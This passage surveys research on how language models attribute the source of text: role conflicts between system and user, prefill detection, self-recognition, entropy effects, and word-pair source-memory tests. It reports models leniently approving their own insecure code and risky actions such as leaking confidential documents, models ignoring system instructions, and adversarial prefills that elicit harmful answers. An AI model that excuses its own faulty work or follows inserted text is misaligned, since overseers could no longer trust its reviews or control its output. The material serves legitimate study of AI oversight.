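Models sometimes mentioned the conflict before answering. The table shows how often this happened in the basic version, and which demand the model then met. It leaves out Qwen 2.5 7B, which mentioned a conflict in only 0.1% of its responses.

| Model | Mentioned the conflict | Then followed the system | Then followed the user | Then followed neither |
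|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.3% | 31% | 38% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 48% | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 46% | 0% | 54% |

The Llama models often pointed out the conflict and then followed the user, so noticing a conflict isn't enough to resolve it correctly. The models may have disregarded the roles or failed to register them, since a model can notice that two instructions are incompatible without registering who gave which.

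After GPT-4o mentioned a conflict, it almost never followed the user alone. Each demand came from the system and the user equally often, so a model that couldn't tell the two sources apart should have followed them about equally often. GPT-4o must therefore have been able to identify the system's instruction in most of these cases. Geng and colleagues attribute this result to OpenAI's training on which roles outrank others. Yet on the simplest prompts in this version, GPT-4o followed the system message only 47% of the time overall, so either being able to identify the roles didn't guarantee obedience, or the model didn't always use that ability.

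The models were much better at following an explicit priority. When the researchers labeled the demands as constraints 1 and 2 and said which should take precedence, Llama 3.1 70B's obedience rose from 14% to between 76% and 80%, depending on where they put this guidance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 20% to about 77%. These models could evidently rank instructions, so their trouble with system messages had a more specific cause. They may not have identified the system message, or they may have identified it without treating its role as a reason to prioritize it.

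Ye and colleagues used their probes to look for the first of these failures. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts adapted from Geng and colleagues' set and compared the system and user scores before the model replied. The ratio of these scores predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's with an AUROC of 0.74. Predictions from the number of tokens and the overall size of the activations had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.60, respectively.

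The value of 0.74 suggests that misperception contributes to the failures, because the ratio should have predicted nothing if the model always identified the roles correctly and then disregarded them for unrelated reasons. But the value is well below the figure near 1 that we would expect if misperception explained every failure and the probe measured it perfectly, so disregard and probe error could both be substantial. Some kinds of instruction may also both shift the scores and be easier to follow, in which case the ratio would predict the outcome without causing it.

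### Where the tag changes the outcome

In some experiments, the role under which a text appears strongly affects what models do with it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* tested whether a model would openly reject a mistake, such as 5 × 16 = 96, that researchers had inserted into the model's own earlier thinking. They asked the model to check its reasoning. In other conditions, they also repeated the mistake verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output, or a system message that labeled it as a memory.

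Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the arithmetic mistakes when they appeared only in its own thinking. It rejected 60% of them when they also appeared in a user's message and 87% when they appeared as a memory, but only 3% when they came from a tool. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of the combinations, at least one change of role significantly improved the rejection rate, and the best change raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

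The researchers also tested whether repeating the mistake helped just by drawing attention to it. When they repeated it as another of the model's own thoughts, the rate rose by only 7 points, which could have been chance. They also wrapped the repeated mistake in markers that named no role. In Qwen 2.5 72B, this raised the rate from 17% to at most 40%, whereas a system message with the memory label raised it to 70%. A system message with a meaningless label helped less than one that mentioned memory, so part of the benefit came from an ordinary word and not from the role tag.

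Changing the role affected how often models openly rejected the mistake, but it made little difference to their final answers. Models often ignored the mistake and worked out the right answer without comment. The researchers selected problems on which the model had at first let the mistake pass, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

These results are compatible with those from the role probes. A bare claim like 5 × 16 = 96 has almost no style and could as easily come from a user, a calculator or the model itself. Tags should have the most influence when the content gives little evidence of its source. The probes' training depends on this, because they could learn to detect tags only if the tags clearly affected how the model represented web text that belonged to no role.

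Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied both where a text appeared and who had written it. They asked ten models to rate code for correctness or risk, and to rate actions such as forwarding a confidential email. In the baseline condition, the code or action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the assistant's turn, either just before the user asked for a rating or in the same response as the rating.

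Models were more lenient towards work in their own turn, especially bad work. In the baseline condition, their ratings almost perfectly separated code that passed its tests from code that failed (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was in its own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline condition, but at 0 when the disclosure was in its own turn. Letting models reason for longer didn't consistently help.

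Moving the text was therefore enough to change the judgement, but the effect was usually much weaker or absent when the rater had not written the text. Claude Sonnet 4 separated good code from bad with an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's code, even when that code was in the assistant's turn. Across pairs of models, raters were most lenient towards their own output. Telling a model in the user's message that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

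One might suppose that a model overlooks faults in its own code because the misunderstanding that produced them also affects its rating. But the same model rated the same code accurately when it appeared in a user's message, so shared misunderstandings can't explain the result by themselves. The assistant's turn can't fully explain it either, because the code of other models in that turn mostly received no special treatment. (There were exceptions. In scenarios about using a computer, for instance, some models were lenient towards actions in their turn that they hadn't chosen.)

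If a model is more lenient towards its own code than towards another model's code in the same position, it must be responding to something other than the role tag, which is the same for both. Leniency doesn't directly measure source attribution, though, because a model might be lenient towards a text without representing it as its own.

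## How models recognise text they did not write in their own turn

A prefill carries the assistant tag, so the tag can't show that someone else wrote it. Nothing else in the network records who wrote it. Because software outside the network picks each token of a reply, the network reads those tokens just as it would read tokens typed by a developer. If a developer inserted exactly the words that the model would have produced, the cache would be the same except for rounding.

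Models may not be able to use even the rounding. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained several open models to answer questions about their own computations, such as which of a layer's specialised parts, called experts, ranked highest for a given word. Running a model slightly differently can change the rounding and so reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. When this happened, the trained models could name one of the two but could only guess which had ranked first.

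A model can detect a prefill only by comparing it with something else, such as how the model usually writes, what it was about to say, or the rest of the conversation.

### Claims that follow the tag

A model that relies on the tag to decide who wrote a text will claim a prefill as its own. To measure how often this happens, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, put each one in an assistant, user or system message, and asked 25 open models who had written it. Every model read the same descriptions, so a model that claimed one only when it appeared in the assistant's turn was judging by position rather than authorship.

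Seven models claimed the descriptions as their own at least 10 percentage points more often in the assistant's turn than elsewhere. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% in the assistant's turn and at most 7% in the other positions. The descriptions had little style, so this fits the earlier evidence that tags matter most when the content gives few clues to its source.

Li and colleagues also changed the activations of six of these models. When they gave a description in the assistant's turn some of the activations it would have had in a user's message, the models claimed it at most 7% of the time. The reverse change made the models claim users' messages more often, though in some models only slightly. So in these models, the represented role causes the claim.

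Li and colleagues call this ability recognising one's own messages, but it produces an error when the text is a prefill. Models without it aren't necessarily better at spotting prefills. Eight of them could reason before answering, yet they claimed at most 8% of the descriptions in their own turn, hardly more than they claimed elsewhere. A model that disowns nearly everything will also disown prefills, without being able to tell them from its own writing.

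### Earlier tests of self-recognition

The first studies of self-recognition mostly showed models text outside the assistant's turn and asked them to identify it. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could distinguish their own text from that of people and other models, and that they favoured it when acting as judges. In 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B that controlled whether the model claimed to have written a text. The text's perplexity (*e* raised to its average surprisal) predicted these claims poorly. This was unexpected, because low perplexity is an obvious sign of a model's own writing. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), for example, uses perplexity as the baseline for judging other methods.

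Not every study found that models could recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on 1,000 texts, 100 from each model, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the results as a consistent failure, rarely above chance. A model could score 90% on the yes-or-no question by always denying authorship, and *Know Thyself?* used that figure as its baseline.

Suppose a model wrote 10% of the texts in a test, and it claims 60% of its own texts and 10% of the others. It is right about 87% of all texts (6% from its own and 81% from the others). This is below the 90% it would score by never claiming a text, even though it is six times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on the model's own texts and the accuracy on the others. Here it is (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

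### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was once the model has seen it. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is beforehand. It is the surprisal the model should expect on average:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every possible next token *x*. Suppose a model that is about to say how many legs a lobster has gives "Ten" a probability of 90% and "Eight" 10%. With natural logarithms, the surprisal of "Ten" is 0.11 and that of "Eight" is 2.30, in units called nats. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats.

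If the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, their average surprisal will equal the entropy. Another writer's tokens will often have higher surprisal, but not always. Someone who always chose the model's most probable token would produce text with lower average surprisal than the model's own sampled text.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy at each token as Llama 3.1 70B read various texts. The median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Because chat replies differ from web pages in many ways, G. and Lindsey also had the model read answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, written by itself and four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any tags. Placing answers in the assistant's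 turn lowered entropy further, so authorship and the tag had separate effects.

To check whether Llama's answers were simply the most predictable, the researchers had all five models read one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy when reading its own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

The researchers then followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through training, comparing its entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text.

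| After this stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without tags |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| Training on preferences | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower by a wider margin | Lower by a wider margin |

The effect depended on the tag at first but not later. Neither fine-tuning nor preference training used text that the model was generating at the time, so a model can acquire the effect without practising on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, which makes its own text less surprising and further increases its confidence.

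G. and Lindsey describe the lower entropy as implicit recognition. That may be too strong, because training could make a model confident about text like its own without the model representing anyone as the author. The measurements do show that a model's predictions have lower entropy on its own text, and the model could use this difference to attribute the text.

### How one unexpected token affects the next prediction

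To see how a surprising word changes what follows, G. and Lindsey took a fixed passage, added a single token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If *H* is the entropy before the added token, *S* the token's surprisal and Δ*H* the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β

(*S* − *H*)/*H* measures how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value, as a fraction of that value. The slope *a* was similar for the chat model in chats and for both the chat and base models on web pages. The constant β was strongly negative in chats and near zero on web pages.

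In a made-up example, *a* is 0.2, β is −0.3 in a chat and 0 elsewhere, and the entropy starts at 1 nat.

| Surprisal of the added token | Next entropy in a chat | Next entropy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 0.54 nats | 0.84 nats |
| 1 nat, as expected | 0.70 nats | 1.00 nat |
| 3 nats | 1.10 nats | 1.40 nats |

For the token with a surprisal of 3 nats, (*S* − *H*)/*H* is 2, so the relative change in a chat is 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.1. By this rule, a reply made of expected tokens becomes steadily easier to predict, and an inserted word to which the model assigns a low probability interrupts this trend.

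The negative β may be partly due to where the researchers took the measurements. In all 20 chats they added the token at the start of the reply, whereas the web passages had no such starting point. A reply can open in many ways and its first word rules most of them out, so entropy would tend to fall there even if the chat format had no special effect.

There is better evidence that surprise itself has an effect. G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Moving the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and moving them towards low surprise lowered it. Moving them along the directions that tracked entropy in the model's own replies had almost no effect. The model therefore represents surprise in a form that later computations use.

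### Easy text that a model disowns

Low surprisal is not enough for a model to claim a text as its own. Models have seen the Declaration of Independence so often in training that they can predict nearly every word, but they don't claim to have written it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various short texts. It gave an average probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own one-sentence news summaries, but near zero to having written famous texts, although it read them with very low entropy.

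Bayes' rule explains why ease alone is poor evidence. Let *S*ₘ be a text's total surprisal for the model, and *S*ₒ its total surprisal under the best available description of how someone else would write. Then

log [P(text | the model) / P(text | someone else)] = *S*ₒ − *S*ₘ

Low surprisal for the model is evidence that it wrote a text only if the text would be more surprising coming from someone else. Everybody who quotes the Declaration uses the same words, so surprisal is low whether the model or someone else is the source, and the difference is little evidence of which one it was. The model must be using something else, perhaps its knowledge of who wrote the text. G. also found that Llama could recognise famous authors from short extracts, and that this ability shared some features with self-recognition.

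Surprisal was more informative when Llama had written everything itself. G. had the model summarise the same 30 articles as a pirate, a librarian, Shakespeare and each of 19 other characters. Then the model, without a character, judged whether it had written the summaries. It gave an 89% probability that it had written the librarian's and 5% that it had written the pirate's. The model was less likely to say it had written a summary when its entropy on that summary differed more between the ordinary assistant and the character (a correlation of −0.81). The same weights had produced all the summaries, so the model was recognising the assistant's style, not everything its weights had written.

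When the model judged summaries while playing a character unlike the assistant, the best predictor of its claims of authorship was instead how much lower its entropy on the text was in character than as the assistant. As the pirate, it gave a 97% probability that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only a 30% probability that it had written the pirate's. G. suggests that the character treats the ordinary assistant as the "someone else" in the Bayesian comparison. The correlations fit that idea but don't show that the model performs the comparison.

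G. also shifted Llama's activations along a direction related to entropy. Shifting them one way made the model label almost every summary as its own, including those written by people, and shifting them the other way made it label almost none as its own. But most of the effect came from shifting activations at the tokens before the summary. When G. shifted only those at the summary's own tokens, the model denied writing its own text, whichever way they were shifted. The direction may therefore affect how readily the model answers "me" more than how well it detects signs of authorship in the summary.

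### Comparing an answer with an earlier intention

A model might also check an answer against what it had been about to say. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's replies varied much more. The chat model's topic seemed to be largely settled before it wrote anything.

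The researchers then started the model's answer with words such as "Haggis is", taken from its own answer to a different prompt that asked it to describe haggis. For all eight prompts, the rest of the reply had higher entropy when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed the specific one. The words were the same in both cases, so their style can't explain the difference.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have written the start of its reply. They asked it to answer the question, then report whether this had happened. They chose five topics on which it usually detected an insertion. For example, when they inserted "Haggis is" after the open prompt, the model would report the insertion.

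Before the model gave its verdict, researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's open prompt with those for the prompt about haggis, leaving the answer's own keys and values unchanged. The model's probability of reporting a prefill had been between 56% and 99%, depending on the topic. After the swap, it was below 1% on four topics and 16% on the fifth.

Swapping could also create a false alarm. When the model had freely chosen a topic, the researchers replaced the cache for the open prompt with the cache for a prompt about a different topic. For all eight prompts, this made the model report a prefill at some point in the reply. In both directions, the swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model must have looked back at the user's turn just before reporting, instead of relying on a judgement made while reading the answer.

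G. and Lindsey interpret the user's turn as the place where the model stores its intention. However, the swapped cache also holds the request. After the second kind of swap, a model that has written about pizza seems to have received a request for haggis, so it could detect the mismatch between question and answer without using a stored intention. Such a mismatch can't explain why the model detected the original insertion, since haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. That detection does suggest that the model registered what it would have chosen.

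Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the request unchanged. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked it to say the first word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, this time taking the activations for the original sentence and adding a pattern that represented bread. Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

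Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the bread pattern after the inserted reply, did not have the same effect. The effect depended on Claude appearing to have had a matching thought before the reply. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence, so the added pattern had not replaced what it read. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network's layers and was weaker in other Claude models.

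These explicit reports seem to rely on a different mechanism from the one through which surprise affects entropy. G. and Lindsey split the change caused by the cache swap into the part along the directions that represented surprise and entropy, and the rest. Applying only the first part left the model's verdict unchanged, while applying only the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model may still have used surprise in a form these directions missed, but it didn't need the form that had changed its next predictions to reach its verdict.

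This could explain why perplexity predicted explicit claims so poorly in the 2025 study of Llama 3 8B. But some explicit reports do depend on entropy, since G. could change Llama's claims about news summaries by moving its activations along an entropy direction. Judging a standalone summary may be a different task from judging the start of one's own answer, since the model has no earlier intention to consult when it judges the summary.

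### Noticing an insertion and going back on it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to replies inserted into ordinary conversations (a different group studied role separation). A model may reject a dangerous reply because it is dangerous, not because the model didn't write it, so they used 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

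The researchers inserted text arguing for one of the options, as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model later said that some of its text was foreign (detection) and whether it ended up rejecting the position in the inserted text (resistance).

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms on its own text. That gives a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. The upper figure is the average of 35% detection and 100% accuracy on its own text, so even then the model missed about two-thirds of the insertions.

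The model often did one thing without the other:

| Where the inserted text was | Detected it but went along with it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one case, an earlier reply named upbeat pop as the best background music. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 chose lo-fi beats without mentioning the change.

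Wang and colleagues separated the effects of style and preference. They compared insertions drafted by the tested model with versions rephrased by another model. They also compared insertions that opposed the tested model's preference with insertions that supported it. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that detected insertions more often than chance. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%.

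| Model | Effect of another model's style on detection | Effect of an opposed preference on detection | Effect of another model's style on resistance | Effect of an opposed preference on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

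In the Claude models, style mainly affected whether they detected an insertion, and preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. In Gemini 3 Flash, style made no difference to detection. The effect of preference on resistance partly follows from how resistance is measured. If the inserted text argues for indie games and the model prefers indie games, it can resist only by abandoning its own preference. A model can also disagree with a text without identifying its source, so resistance is weak evidence of source attribution.

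Detection depended heavily on the question. In the main test, Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, its balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning that opposed its preference rose to 96%. But that figure exaggerates its ability to recognise its own thinking. The researchers could not insert text into the model's real reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply, between tags that Opus 4.5 rarely uses there for casual questions. When it detected inserted reasoning, it mentioned this kind of unusual structure in 97% of its explanations.

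Its explanations cited other signs when the text was inserted elsewhere. When the inserted text began an answer, the explanations most often mentioned a voice unlike the model's own (77%), followed by claims to experiences or preferences that it doesn't have (57%), such as enjoying a chewy sweet. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, they often mentioned that it contradicted the model's later answer (50%). A model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict, but the effect of rephrasing is independent evidence that voice matters in the Claude models.

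In longer transcripts, models relied on cues that had little to do with authorship. Some, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to say they had written a programming transcript if the work in it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 was best at judging programming transcripts and close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

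Opus 4.5's apparent success at recognising messages from GPT-5.2 came partly from a software fault. When the researchers' program reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden formatting marks to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these marks as a reason for judging a message foreign, and its verdicts changed once the researchers removed them. The model had correctly noticed the odd formatting, but it was not recognising another writer.

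Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test in which every model read the same conversations, some with one assistant reply replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the conversations came from older public collections, so the tested models had not written the original replies either. The test therefore measured whether a model could tell that a reply didn't belong in a conversation, not whether it could recognise its own. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on replaced replies, and they rarely did.

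### Disowning harmful replies

A reply can also seem foreign because the model would normally refuse to give it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) studied ten open models after a prefill had led them to answer harmful requests, and asked each model whether it had intended its reply. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25% of the replies as intended.

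Qwen3-14B was best at telling replies it gave without a prefill from replies that followed one. It claimed 87% of the first group and 13% of the second. But the replies without a prefill were mostly refusals and those with one were mostly harmful answers, so a model that disowned anything harmful would score well without recognising its own writing.

Several other results suggest that the models were doing roughly this. Llama and Gemma models usually explained their denials by citing their policies or a failure of their safety measures. When the researchers suppressed the mechanism that makes models refuse, the difference between the two kinds of reply almost disappeared in all six models they tested. Similar changes unrelated to refusal also reduced the difference in some models, so refusal isn't the only factor. When the inserted text was harmless, two Qwen models no longer distinguished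 it from their own replies, although the Gemma models still did.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Qwen models that often said they hadn't meant a harmful reply almost always denied that anyone had tampered with it. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to answer the question about intention correctly. The larger ones improved on that question but not on the one about tampering. If the training had taught them to recognise text they hadn't written, they should have improved on both.

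### Ease and effort in people and models

Like human fluency, low surprisal can have several causes, and having written the text is only one of them. People who remembered the list well could discount the familiarity of "Sebastian Weisdorf", and Llama may similarly discount the low surprisal of the Declaration of Independence because it can identify its source.

Text that a model finds easy to predict is more likely to be its own, but people interpret ease differently. In the source monitoring framework, a memory with traces of effort seems self-generated, while a thought that came easily may be mistaken for something perceived. In the fluency experiments, people took ease as a sign that they had come across a word before, not that they had produced it.

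People can also notice that something feels easy, even if they are wrong about why. A model, by contrast, may be unable to report its own entropy, which researchers calculate from its output. Geiping argues that models can't learn to describe their internal states accurately from ordinary training, because it never shows them those states. When trained on correct answers taken from their current computations, models did learn, with varying success, to report values such as the entropy of a prediction or the probability they had given a word. The information was therefore already available, but the models had to learn to put it into words. Surprise can still influence a model that can't report it, just as an earlier reading can influence someone who doesn't remember it.

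A person who remembers struggling to find a word has evidence that they found it themselves. The closest equivalent in a model is the stored intention, which is whatever the model computed during the user's turn about what it would say. An inserted answer leaves this intact, because later tokens can't change what was computed at earlier ones. But a stored intention is evidence only of what the model was likely to say, so it matches an inserted word equally well if the word happens to agree with it. Written reasoning looks more like a record of effort, but a developer can insert that too.

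## Tests of source memory in models

Prefill experiments test whether a model can detect that words in its own turn came from someone else. Psychologists more often test whether people can identify, after a delay, the words they thought of themselves. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) gave a test of this kind to six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 (two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion), and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

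### Word pairs, at once and after a delay

The task comes from research on people. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* describes a version in which participants read aloud well-known word pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". Some pairs appear complete, while others show only the first letter of the second word, so participants have to think of the rest. Later they see the first word alone and say whether they saw or imagined its partner.

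Ranjan and colleagues sent each word pair to the model in a user message, as short structured data with a slot for each word. The model had to copy the second word if its slot was filled, or supply an English word of its own if the slot was blank. It also rated how closely the two words were related, from 0 to 100. To attribute the second word, the model had to answer "external" if the user had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it, then rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

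In the immediate test, the model judged each word's source either in the same reply in which it wrote the word or two turns later. All six models correctly labeled all their own words as internal, but their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94% right in the same reply and 100% over several turns, while the basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma got 48% over several turns.

In the delayed test, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind, before the researchers asked about any of them. They then gave it the first word of each pair, one at a time, in the same conversation. In half the conversations, they also told the model with each new word whether its previous answer had been right. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each model at each combination of length and feedback, collecting 72,000 source judgements in all.

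| Delayed test | Supplied words correct | Model's own words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Ranjan and colleagues describe the first row as a reversal because models had done better on their own words in the immediate test. But uneven scores can come from guessing, as with the doctor's and lawyer's statements. A model that always answers "internal" scores 100% on its own words and 0% on supplied ones, and always answering "external" gives the opposite scores.

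### Discrimination and bias

Ranjan and colleagues therefore also used signal detection theory, which separates how well a model distinguishes two kinds of item from how much it favours one answer. Let *H* be the share of its own words that a model calls internal, and *F* the share of supplied words that it calls internal. Then

- discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

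where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion *p* of the curve below it. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. (Despite the similar symbol, *d*′ isn't the probability *d* of remembering a source.) A positive *c* means that the model leans towards "external".

A model that labels 84% of its own words and 16% of supplied words as internal has a *d*′ of 2 and no bias. A model that labels 16% of each kind as internal has a *d*′ of 0 and a *c* of 1. The second model's answers carry no information about the source, even though it gets 84% of supplied words right and only 16% of its own, which could be mistaken for a much better memory for supplied words.

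Without feedback, *d*′ was close to 0 for most models in the delayed test. The exception was Llama 3.3, which averaged 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. Its performance was better than these values may suggest, because the researchers adjusted the counts to keep perfect scores from producing infinite values. With the standard form of that adjustment, the maximum *d*′ is only 2.77 for ten words and 3.38 for twenty, so Llama 3.3 fell further short of the maximum in the longer conversations.

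For most models, then, the advantage for supplied words came largely from a tendency to answer "external". For example, one of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, when given no feedback, called all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations and none of them in the other 24.

Feedback mostly changed the bias. If the averages in the table came from a single model, feedback would have moved *c* from 0.5 to about 0 and *d*′ from 0.4 to 0.3. Individual models differed, though. In the shorter conversations, feedback raised Llama 3.3's *d*′ to 2.28 and lowered the basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma's to −0.95, so Gemma tended to give the wrong answer.

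Random guessing can't produce a value that far below zero. Part of the effect may come from the feedback, which named the correct source of the previous word. Each source supplied five of the ten test words, so in a random order, consecutive words share a source only four times in nine. A model that repeated the source named in the feedback would be right 44% of the time and have a *d*′ of about −0.3. The rest of the effect suggests that Gemma could partly distinguish the two kinds of word but attached the wrong answer to each.

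In the immediate test, the bias was usually in the opposite direction. Over several turns, this Gemma model called all its own words internal, but also 52% of the supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues describe its accuracy on supplied words as chance, but a model that was guessing would also have got half its own words wrong. This one classified 74% of all the words correctly.

### When the model fails to copy a word

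Before answering the source question, models sometimes wrote a different word in place of the one the user had supplied. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. The basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma did this with 63% of supplied words when it did everything in one reply, and with 10% when the task was spread over several turns. In the one-reply condition, it correctly attributed all 53 words it had copied correctly.

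In the immediate test, failing to copy a word cut the odds of a correct source judgement by about 98% across the models. But when a model miscopies a word, it is debatable which judgement is correct. Suppose the user supplies "bed" and "tired", and the model writes "sleep" as the second word. If the model then answers "internal", it is right about "sleep", which it came up with, but the answer is scored as an error. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the question is ill-posed in such cases. Some of the apparent source errors in the immediate test may therefore be correct judgements about the word the model wrote instead of the one the user supplied.

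Copying failures explain much less of the delayed results. Without feedback, models answered correctly for 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had not. With feedback, the figures were 53% and 59%. Feedback multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7 in the shorter conversations and by more in the longer ones.

### People and models on the same words

Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier study of people. That study built the pairs from 36 lists of associated words, like the list that made people think they had heard "window". People given such pairs do well above chance but make many errors, and they tend to think they saw words they had only imagined. Most models did better than people in the immediate test and worse in the delayed one. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in design and in the number of trials.

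After a delay, the models favored "external", and people's errors lean the same way. Ranjan and colleagues argue that the source monitoring framework predicts the advantage for supplied words, because perceived things leave more perceptual and contextual detail in memory. Such detail would explain how someone tells two sources apart, but most of these models hardly did that, and a model can prefer one answer without it.

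How closely the words were related also affected people and models differently. People are more likely to think they saw an imagined word if it came to mind easily, as related words do. In the delayed test, models were slightly more accurate on related pairs. Ranjan and colleagues consider the effect negligible, but their estimate is for a one-point difference on a 100-point scale. By that estimate, a 50-point difference would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.35, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 57%.

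In the immediate test, the same difference in relatedness lowered the odds of a copying failure by about a quarter, probably because the model would have predicted a related word anyway, which makes it easier to reproduce. In people, this ease leads to mistakes about a word's source. However, the relatedness ratings came from the models themselves, and nobody varied relatedness experimentally, so something else about the pairs could explain the result.

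Feedback may also affect people and models differently. In *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) found that people judged the source of imagined items better with feedback about accuracy than with feedback about speed, and their confidence more closely matched whether they were right. In the models, the gain on self-generated words came with an almost equal loss on supplied words.

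After a delay, the models' confidence was little help in telling correct answers from wrong ones. Within the same conversation, their confidence was on average only 0.001 points higher for correct answers on the six-point scale. It was 0.06 points higher for correct answers without feedback, but 0.06 points higher for wrong answers with feedback. People in the earlier study were also equally sure of correct and mistaken judgements about imagined words.

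### What the delayed test measures

A delayed test measures what a person has retained. If a model still has the whole conversation in its context window, the test becomes a search of that text. The model has to find the message containing the right first word, check whether its second slot was blank, and answer "internal" or "external" accordingly, and it could fail at any of these steps.

The role tags don't directly give the answer. The model had to copy the supplied words, so all the second words appear in the assistant's turn, whoever thought of them. A model that relied only on the assistant tag would call them all internal. To answer correctly, it also has to check the user's message. Similarly, someone who had typed out a letter from notes and filled in some missing words would have to go back to the notes to tell which words were their own.

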